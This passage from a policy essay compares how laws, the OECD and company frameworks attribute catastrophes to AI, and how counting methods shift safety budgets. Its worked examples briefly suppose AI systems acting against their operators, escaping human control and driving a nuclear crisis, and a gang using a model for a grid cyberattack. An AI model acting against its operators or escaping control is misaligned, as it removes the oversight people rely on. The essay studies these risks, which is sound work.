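The gang's model comes under a different duty. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The draft guidance does not cover that duty (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*), so it is less clear how far the model's maker would have to trace what the gang did with its code.

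The start date for high-risk systems is less settled. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for these systems.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses nearly the same causal phrase. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Because the definition includes "use", a system that works as intended can still be part of an incident. The OECD would count the blackout through both AI systems, and it would count 7 of the 10 disasters in the worked example. It uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for dangers that have not yet done harm. The definitions are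 meant to help governments collect comparable records, and they don't require anyone to report anything.

### What company frameworks compare a model with

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. The companies apply these frameworks before a disaster, so they consider how much a model could add to the danger, rather than how much it did add. This requires a baseline scenario for comparison, and the companies have chosen different ones.

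| Company | Compared with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021, for biological and chemical weapons |
| Anthropic | For example, the best AI models of 2023, for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI, for misuse |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the only one of the three to make newness a general condition. OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021. The comparison includes who could do it and at what cost, so even if a government's hackers might have been able to cause the blackout in 2021, the danger can still count as new if this gang could not have done so for the same money.

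The choice of date affects the result, as the choice of any comparison world does. A new model might quadruple an amateur's chance of making some weapon on OpenAI's comparison but only double it on Anthropic's.

The companies also define the size of a catastrophe differently from the laws. OpenAI's own definition requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves legal definitions to separate documents. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal definitions, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and EU rules. It adopts "materially contribute" and the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. A disaster that killed 200 people could therefore count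 as a catastrophe under that framework but not under OpenAI's own definition.

The table shows how each rule would treat the blackout. For the companies' frameworks, it shows whether they would have covered the danger in advance.

| Rule | Does it cover the blackout? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Probably not, because people directed the attack |
| EU AI Act | Yes, through the grid company's system, and perhaps through the gang's model |
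| OECD definition | Yes, through both systems |
| OpenAI | Yes, if the model could automate attacks on well-defended targets or find and exploit important software flaws |
| Anthropic | Probably not, because the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, if the model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |

The company frameworks would not have covered the misclassified sensor readings, because the companies assess their own frontier models. But better software for classifying those readings might have been just as effective at preventing the blackout.

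### When a rival releases a similar model

The baselines of 2021, 2023 or a world without generative AI stay fixed as new models come out. Companies take rivals' models into account later, when they decide how strong their own safeguards must be, and marginal risk affects what they do at that stage.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it, citing Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

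The conditions do limit OpenAI, but the requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is a weak one. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could fall to 41% and still meet it. The condition about overall risk therefore has to be the main limit, and it depends on the company's own estimate of what attackers would do if they could choose between the two models. OpenAI was still using this framework in September 2026, when it rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had said it would revise the framework.

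Google DeepMind's written policy is more permissive. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets assessors deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable consider whether other public models are as capable and less protected, in which case releasing one more adds little risk. The framework does not require Google to announce this or stay ahead of the rival. For models that could automate AI research, where the worry includes systems escaping control, the corresponding list of considerations omits rivals' models. This difference makes sense because one company's unsafe system does not take the place of another's. In both cases, Google may still compare its security against theft with other companies'.

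GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped this unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now commits to delaying if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong case that they are safe. It also commits to delaying, if necessary, to match competitors that all have strong protections. It makes no such commitment if competitors are close behind and careless, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

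If Anthropic uses marginal risk to justify going ahead while the danger from the whole industry is high, it must publish its comparison with competitors. When that argument plays a major role, its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small, since outsiders could otherwise mistake "little added risk" for "little risk".

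### The cost of counting too much or too little

A broad phrase such as "directly or indirectly" covers cases where AI barely mattered. Suppose 1,000 serious accidents a year happen at places that use high-risk AI, and the AI made a difference in 40. Providers who fear a fine for not reporting might report most of the 1,000. Regulators would then spend much of their time on accidents where the AI made no difference, and newspapers would probably describe all the reported accidents as caused by AI. If twice as many places adopted AI, the number of reports could double without AI becoming any more dangerous.

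Narrow wording can cause evidence to be lost. If companies had to report only the accidents that they could prove would not have happened without AI, they might report 10 of the 40, and nobody would know to keep the logs from the other 30. A regulator can discard a weak report later but can't recreate a deleted log. Narrow wording can also leave disasters out of safety plans. SB 53 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but they don't have to plan for disasters like the blackout, in which a person stays in charge.

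For reporting, the broad European wording is probably the better choice, as long as the form also includes a question about other causes. The argument is weaker for a rule that imposes a fine or halts a release, because a mistaken attribution would then do the company far more harm than some extra paperwork.

### What no court has decided

SB 53 does not define "materially contribute". Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under it, and no court appears to have interpreted the phrase yet. A judge might borrow from injury law, where California's standard jury instructions require a "substantial factor" to be more than remote or trivial. Those instructions also let a judge add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. That addition could decide a case in which two companies' models had each given the gang working code. Both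 contributions would be more than trivial, but neither would be a substantial factor, because the harm would have occurred without it.

"Meaningful human oversight" is just as open to interpretation. A gang member who approves each step without reading it is technically supervising the attack, like the officers in the worked example who approve every recommendation. If a court accepted that as oversight, criminals could take an attack outside the definition by having someone approve each step unread.

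These definitions determine who must plan and report, but they don't settle who must pay for the harm. A family suing over the blackout would have to prove causation under ordinary injury law, and the court might then divide the fault under proportionate liability.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, so a company's wording can become enforceable. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* for complying with the law, and Anthropic also keeps separate compliance documents. Anthropic's promises to delay and the conditions on OpenAI's competitor clause are in other policies, which are voluntary, and it is unclear whether a court could hold either company to them.

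## How the method of counting changes priorities

If a government spends its safety budget first on the cause with the largest figure in its reports of AI disasters, its choice will depend on how the assessor counted. The table compares results for the worked example, in which 10 disasters happen in every 1,000 runs.

| How the assessor counts | AI | Political crisis | Human error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
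| Direct causes only | 20% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Removing one cause at a time | 70% | 80% | 80% | 230% |
| Shapley shares | 37% | 32% | 32% | 100% |

(The top row assumes that the officer acts last on the joint and no-AI routes. The Shapley shares add up to 100% before rounding.)

Human error ranks first when the assessor counts only direct causes. When the assessor removes one cause at a time, crises tie with human error and AI ranks last. AI ranks first when the assessor uses Shapley shares, because it is the only cause on the autonomous route, while crises and human error split the no-AI route. All three methods use the same ten disasters. An engineer who ranked the causes by Fussell-Vesely importance would get the same result as removing one cause at a time.

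### Halving one cause or two

A government can't eliminate political crises or human error, but it might make them half as common. It might also halve how often AI systems act against their operators and how often they shorten the time people have to make decisions.

| What the government halves | Risk cut, per 1,000 | Sum of the separate cuts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role | 3.5 | |
| Political crises | 4 | |
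| Human error | 4 | |
| AI's role and human error | 6.25 | 7.5 |
| Political crises and human error | 6 | 8 |
| All three | 7.6 | 11.5 |

The effects of the separate cuts overlap because the joint route needs all three causes. Halving AI's role would prevent 2.5 of that route's 5 disasters, and so would halving human error. Doing both would prevent 3.75 rather than 5, because some disasters would be prevented by either cut alone.

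Crises and human error have the largest separate effects, but reducing both lowers the risk less than reducing any other pair of causes. They contribute to the same two routes, so the risk from the autonomous route stays the same. Officials who funded work on the top two causes in the but-for ranking would lower the risk by 6 in 1,000. They would lower it more by pairing either cause with AI.

Some good measures do not reduce any of the three causes. If the compulsory wait restored the missing check nine times in ten, it would cut the risk by 4.5 in 1,000, a larger cut than halving any single cause would achieve. An official who started from a list of causes might never think of it, because it would leave crises, mistakes and fast software as common as before.

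### Cost, tractability and neglect

When nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, Ord's ideal portfolio funds each one "in proportion to its contribution to total risk", as quoted in *A critique of The Precipice*. Ord wrote this rule for separate risks, and when causes overlap, its answer depends on how they are counted. With a budget of $100 million, AI would receive $20 million if officials counted direct causes, $30 million if they scaled the but-for figures down to total 100%, and $37 million if they used Shapley shares.

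Ord accepts that tractability, meaning how much a given effort would reduce a risk, is a key consideration, but the critic's own objection is that he hardly tries to estimate it. Hypothetical costs show how much it can matter.

| What the government halves | Cost | Risk cut, per 1,000 | Risk cut for each $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role | $35 million | 3.5 | 1 |
| Human error | $80 million | 4 | 0.5 |
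| Political crises | $160 million | 4 | 0.25 |

The first money should go to reducing AI's role, although halving that role lowers the risk least. If halving AI's role cost $140 million instead, human error should come first. Each method of counting would give AI the same share of the risk at either cost.

Officials also need to recalculate after each purchase. Once they have halved AI's role, halving human error cuts the risk by a further 2.75 in 1,000 instead of 4, so each $10 million achieves about a third less than the table shows.

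How neglected a cause is matters because people usually make the cheapest improvements first. Suppose the armed forces have spent a lot on training officers, but nobody has given the decision-support software the schedule of military exercises. Sending it the schedule might cost $1 million and prevent 0.5 disasters in 1,000 runs. That is only 5% of the total risk, but the government would have to spend $10 million on reducing human error to prevent as many.

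### When one risk makes another matter less

The benefit of removing a risk can depend on the size of other risks even when they have no causes in common. Suppose humanity faces two independent risks of extinction, one of 90% and one of 10%. It survives only if it escapes both, so the total risk is:

**Total risk = 1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.1) = 91%**

Removing the larger risk lowers the total from 91% to 10%, a fall of 81 percentage points. Removing the smaller one lowers it to 90%, a fall of 1 point. The larger risk is nine times the size of the smaller, but removing it lowers the total 81 times as much, because escaping the smaller danger does little good if the larger one will probably kill everyone anyway.

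The two falls add up to 82 points, less than the total of 91. The missing 9 points are the cases where both dangers would have struck, so removing only one would not prevent the catastrophe. In the joint route, by contrast, every cause was necessary and the figures added up to more than the total.

Ord notes in an appendix to *The Precipice* that this effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. It is also small for his own estimates. If his risks of 10% from unaligned AI and 3.3% from engineered pathogens were independent, removing the first would reduce total risk by about 3.2 times as much as removing the second, instead of 3 times.

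The effect matters more to people who are very pessimistic about AI. Suppose a programme could remove a 10% risk of extinction from pandemics. Someone who put the risk from AI at 1% would expect the programme to lower the total by 9.9 points, while someone who put it at 90% would expect 1 point. The first person would value the programme about ten times as much, even if they agreed about pandemics. This calculation assumes that the two risks are independent, but an AI system that helped somebody make a pathogen would link them.

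### How health researchers rank overlapping risks

The Global Burden of Disease study has ranked overlapping causes for more than thirty years. It measures health loss in disability-adjusted life-years, which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 2023.

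The method resembles the but-for test. For each risk factor, it estimates how much health loss would disappear if everyone's exposure fell to the level that carries the least risk and the other risk factors stayed the same.

| Risk factors | Share of all health loss in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Behavioural, such as smoking | 28.9% |
| Metabolic, such as high blood pressure | 18.1% |
| Environmental and occupational, such as air pollution | 16.0% |
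| Sum of the three groups | 63.0% |
| All 88 risk factors together | 45.5% |

The sum is 17.5 points too high because some health loss is counted in two or three groups. The overlap is much larger for some diseases. In *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, the fractions for separate risk factors add up to almost 270% for ischaemic heart disease and 133% for lung cancer.

Researchers often combine the fractions of a disease attributed to overlapping causes by multiplying the fractions not attributed to each cause, then subtracting the product from 1. In an example from *Comparison of Methods Used to Estimate the Global Burden of Disease*, two kinds of inadequate breastfeeding account for 20% and 10% of a disease, so together they account for 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. This method usually overestimates the joint effect, because people exposed to one risk are often exposed to the other.

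A second correction deals with risks that act through other risks. Salty food damages the heart partly by raising blood pressure, so counting both in full would count the same damage twice. Hay and colleagues adjust for 165 such links. They acknowledge that they assume joint risks multiply, and that the combined effect of some risks may be larger or smaller than this assumption implies.

The multiplication rule would go badly wrong in the worked example.

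| Causes removed | Reduction by the multiplication rule | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| AI and political crises | 94% | 100% |
| Political crises and human error | 96% | 80% |

An official who relied on the rule would choose the wrong pair of causes to remove. In the example, crises and human error always act together, so removing both achieves no more than removing one. Anyone assessing AI catastrophes therefore needs at least a rough model of the routes to catastrophe before combining percentages.

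#### What the ranking leaves out

High blood pressure accounts for 8.4% of all health loss, more than any other single risk factor. Particulate air pollution follows with 8.2%, then smoking and high blood sugar with 5.8% each. The uncertainty ranges for the top two are nearly identical, so their order means little. Air pollution's rank also depends on grouping, because the entry combines outdoor pollution with smoke from household fuels. An assessor makes the same kind of choice when listing all military AI as one cause or each product separately.

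Even the direction of a trend can depend on the unit. Between 2010 and 2023, the total health loss due to metabolic risks rose by 30.7% because the population grew and aged, but the age-adjusted rate per person fell by 6.7%. A government needs the total to plan hospitals, but the adjusted rate is better for judging whether prevention works. Similarly, the number of AI accidents may rise because more people use AI, even as each use becomes safer.

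The ranking doesn't show which risks are easiest to reduce either. High body weight is among the ten leading risks, and Hay and colleagues note that no one has managed to reverse the rise in obesity at the population level. Over the same period, the age-adjusted loss due to unsafe sanitation fell by 54.4%. The contrast is large, though economic growth, and not only sanitation programmes, probably explains part of that fall. New weight-loss drugs may also make obesity easier to reduce than it has been.

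In Think Global Health's *Around the world chronic diseases are rising*, epidemiologist Prabhat Jha of the University of Toronto calls the study's figures for global risk factors "not reliable" because they depend on complex models with sparse data. Hay and colleagues used more than 55,000 sources on people's exposure to risks. There is far less evidence for ranking the causes of a future AI catastrophe, so the order would probably be much less stable.

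### What investigators find and what they fix

Accident investigators also set priorities when they choose what to recommend. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel studied how Swedish investigators do this, starting with eight investigation manuals. They reported in 2009 that all eight treated accidents as complicated but linear sequences of causes, and that investigators' findings reflected those assumptions, a pattern they called "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find".

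The same could easily happen in an inquiry into an AI disaster. If the inquiry's form offers only operator error and equipment failure as causes, it will record the war in the nuclear example as operator error, because the software worked as its makers intended. An AI safety agency with a form about AI systems would record the same war as an AI incident.

*What you find is not always what you fix* is based on interviews with 22 investigators in fields such as rail, shipping, nuclear power and health care. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", the level at which somebody could offer a practical remedy. *Olycksutredning och sedan?* ("Accident investigation, and then?"), by Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012), adds that investigators chose remedies only partly by which causes mattered most, and also by how easily they could think of a concrete proposal. Some organisations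 then resisted the proposals because of the cost, or because safety was not a priority for them. Even a balanced investigation can therefore lead to changes that address some important causes and neglect others.

Investigators can reasonably stop at practical remedies, since recommending world peace would be no use, but this causes problems when readers mistake the list of remedies for a list of causes. After an AI-related near miss, a supplier could update its software within weeks, while better relations between two governments might take decades. Reports would then be full of software fixes, and someone who counted them might conclude that software was the main danger.

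The interviews come from one country and mostly from 2007, but later work is consistent with them. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* found that health care investigators still focused on what individuals did, and that a third of their recommendations were to review existing policies or educate staff. Better methods may not be enough to change this. Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson (2022), who study air traffic organisations, point out in *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* that investigators using advanced methods face the same everyday pressures as everyone else. None of these studies measured whether different recommendations would have prevented more accidents.

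### Separate funds for AI, nuclear and biological risk

*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* argues that people who treat existential risks as nearly independent end up dividing them into separate "cause areas", such as advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. This division is useful because a specialist in missile treaties may know nothing about machine learning, and donors can see who is responsible for what, but it doesn't suit disasters with several causes.

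Two funds can both claim the same prevented disaster. Suppose an AI fund halves AI's role in the worked example and a nuclear fund halves political crises. The AI fund reports preventing 3.5 disasters in 1,000 runs, and the nuclear fund reports preventing 4. These claims add up to 7.5, but together the funds have prevented 6.25. Each claim would be correct if the other fund had done nothing. The same could happen with a biological attack planned with an AI model, if one fund pays for safeguards on the model and another for stricter checks by companies that sell DNA.

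The funds could avoid this by publishing a joint figure. They could also agree on an order, so that the second fund reports only what it adds, which is 2.75 if the nuclear fund goes second and 2.25 if the AI fund does. Neither fund would want to go second, and Shapley shares would split the credit between them fairly.

Leaving a risk outside every fund's remit may do more harm than letting two funds claim it. If the AI fund supports only work on systems that act against their operators, and the nuclear fund supports only treaties, nobody pays for the compulsory wait. The joint route accounts for half the total risk, and neither fund's remit covers officers' working conditions.

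A gap can also appear when both funds calculate correctly. Suppose a military exercise would trigger false alarms in an AI warning system and in an older radar system, and either alarm would prompt a launch. Fixing each system costs $10 million. The AI fund calculates that fixing the AI system alone would prevent nothing, because the radar alarm would still sound. The nuclear fund reaches the same conclusion about the radar. Both reject the project, although fixing both systems for $20 million would have prevented the war. Somebody has to be responsible for evaluating combinations of fixes to find such projects.

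#### Money taken from older causes

People who work on nuclear weapons or pandemics could fear that counting AI in every disaster it contributes to will draw money away from their work. Suppose a foundation reads that AI is involved in 70% of the risk and moves its money from hotlines between rival governments to AI safety. AI's role halves, but without the hotlines crises become 50% more common, so the total risk falls only from 10 in 1,000 to 9.25 in 1,000. If the foundation had kept the hotlines and found extra money for AI safety, the total risk would have fallen to 6.5 in 1,000.

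Labeling a catastrophe an AI disaster can also direct attention to the wrong remedy. Before the strike on the school in Minab, Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. A government that attributed the strike only to AI might buy better software without rebuilding the team.

This is a good argument against using the 70% as a budget share. It is a weaker argument for leaving AI out of the count, because doing so would lead officials to overlook cheap measures like sending the software the exercise schedule. Only funders' accounts could show how much money has actually moved from older causes to AI safety. If most of the money for AI safety comes from donors who would never have paid for hotlines, older causes lose little.

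### Matching the method to the decision

| Decision | What to work out |
|---|---|
| Whether to ban, delay or change an AI system | The change in total risk, compared with whatever would replace the system |
| Which measures to buy with a fixed budget | The risk that each measure, and each promising combination, would remove per dollar |
| How to divide a bill or a compensation fund | Shapley shares, with the list of causes agreed beforehand |
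| Whether AI systems are escaping human control | The number of incidents in which AI was the direct cause |
| How to stop an accident from happening again | An explanation of the whole system, without shares |

Some decisions need two methods, one after the other. An inquiry can use CAST, an accident analysis method based on control, to suggest measures. Someone then still has to estimate, however roughly, how much each measure would reduce the total risk.

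Researchers could test whether the choice of figures affects what officials fund. They could give several hundred officials the invented costs above and a budget of $115 million, with each measure funded fully or not at all. One group would see only Shapley shares, another only but-for fractions, and a third the risk that each measure and combination would remove. The best purchase is to halve both AI's role and human error, so the researchers could count how many officials in each group chose it. The experiment would show which figures mislead people, though officials with a real budget also have to deal with lobbying and elections.

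A harder test would be to take an old ranking from the Global Burden of Disease study and compare countries that spent according to rank with countries that chose measures by their estimated effect per dollar. Countries differ in wealth and existing health services, so they would need careful matching.

Accident investigation would be easier to study because near misses are common in hospitals and aviation. Two teams could investigate the same near misses, one with a conventional manual and the other with CAST. Several years later, an independent panel could check which recommendations the organisations had adopted and how much each had cost. To find out whether similar incidents had become rarer, researchers would need to assign whole hospitals or airlines at random to one method, because an organisation that received both reports would probably act on some recommendations from each.
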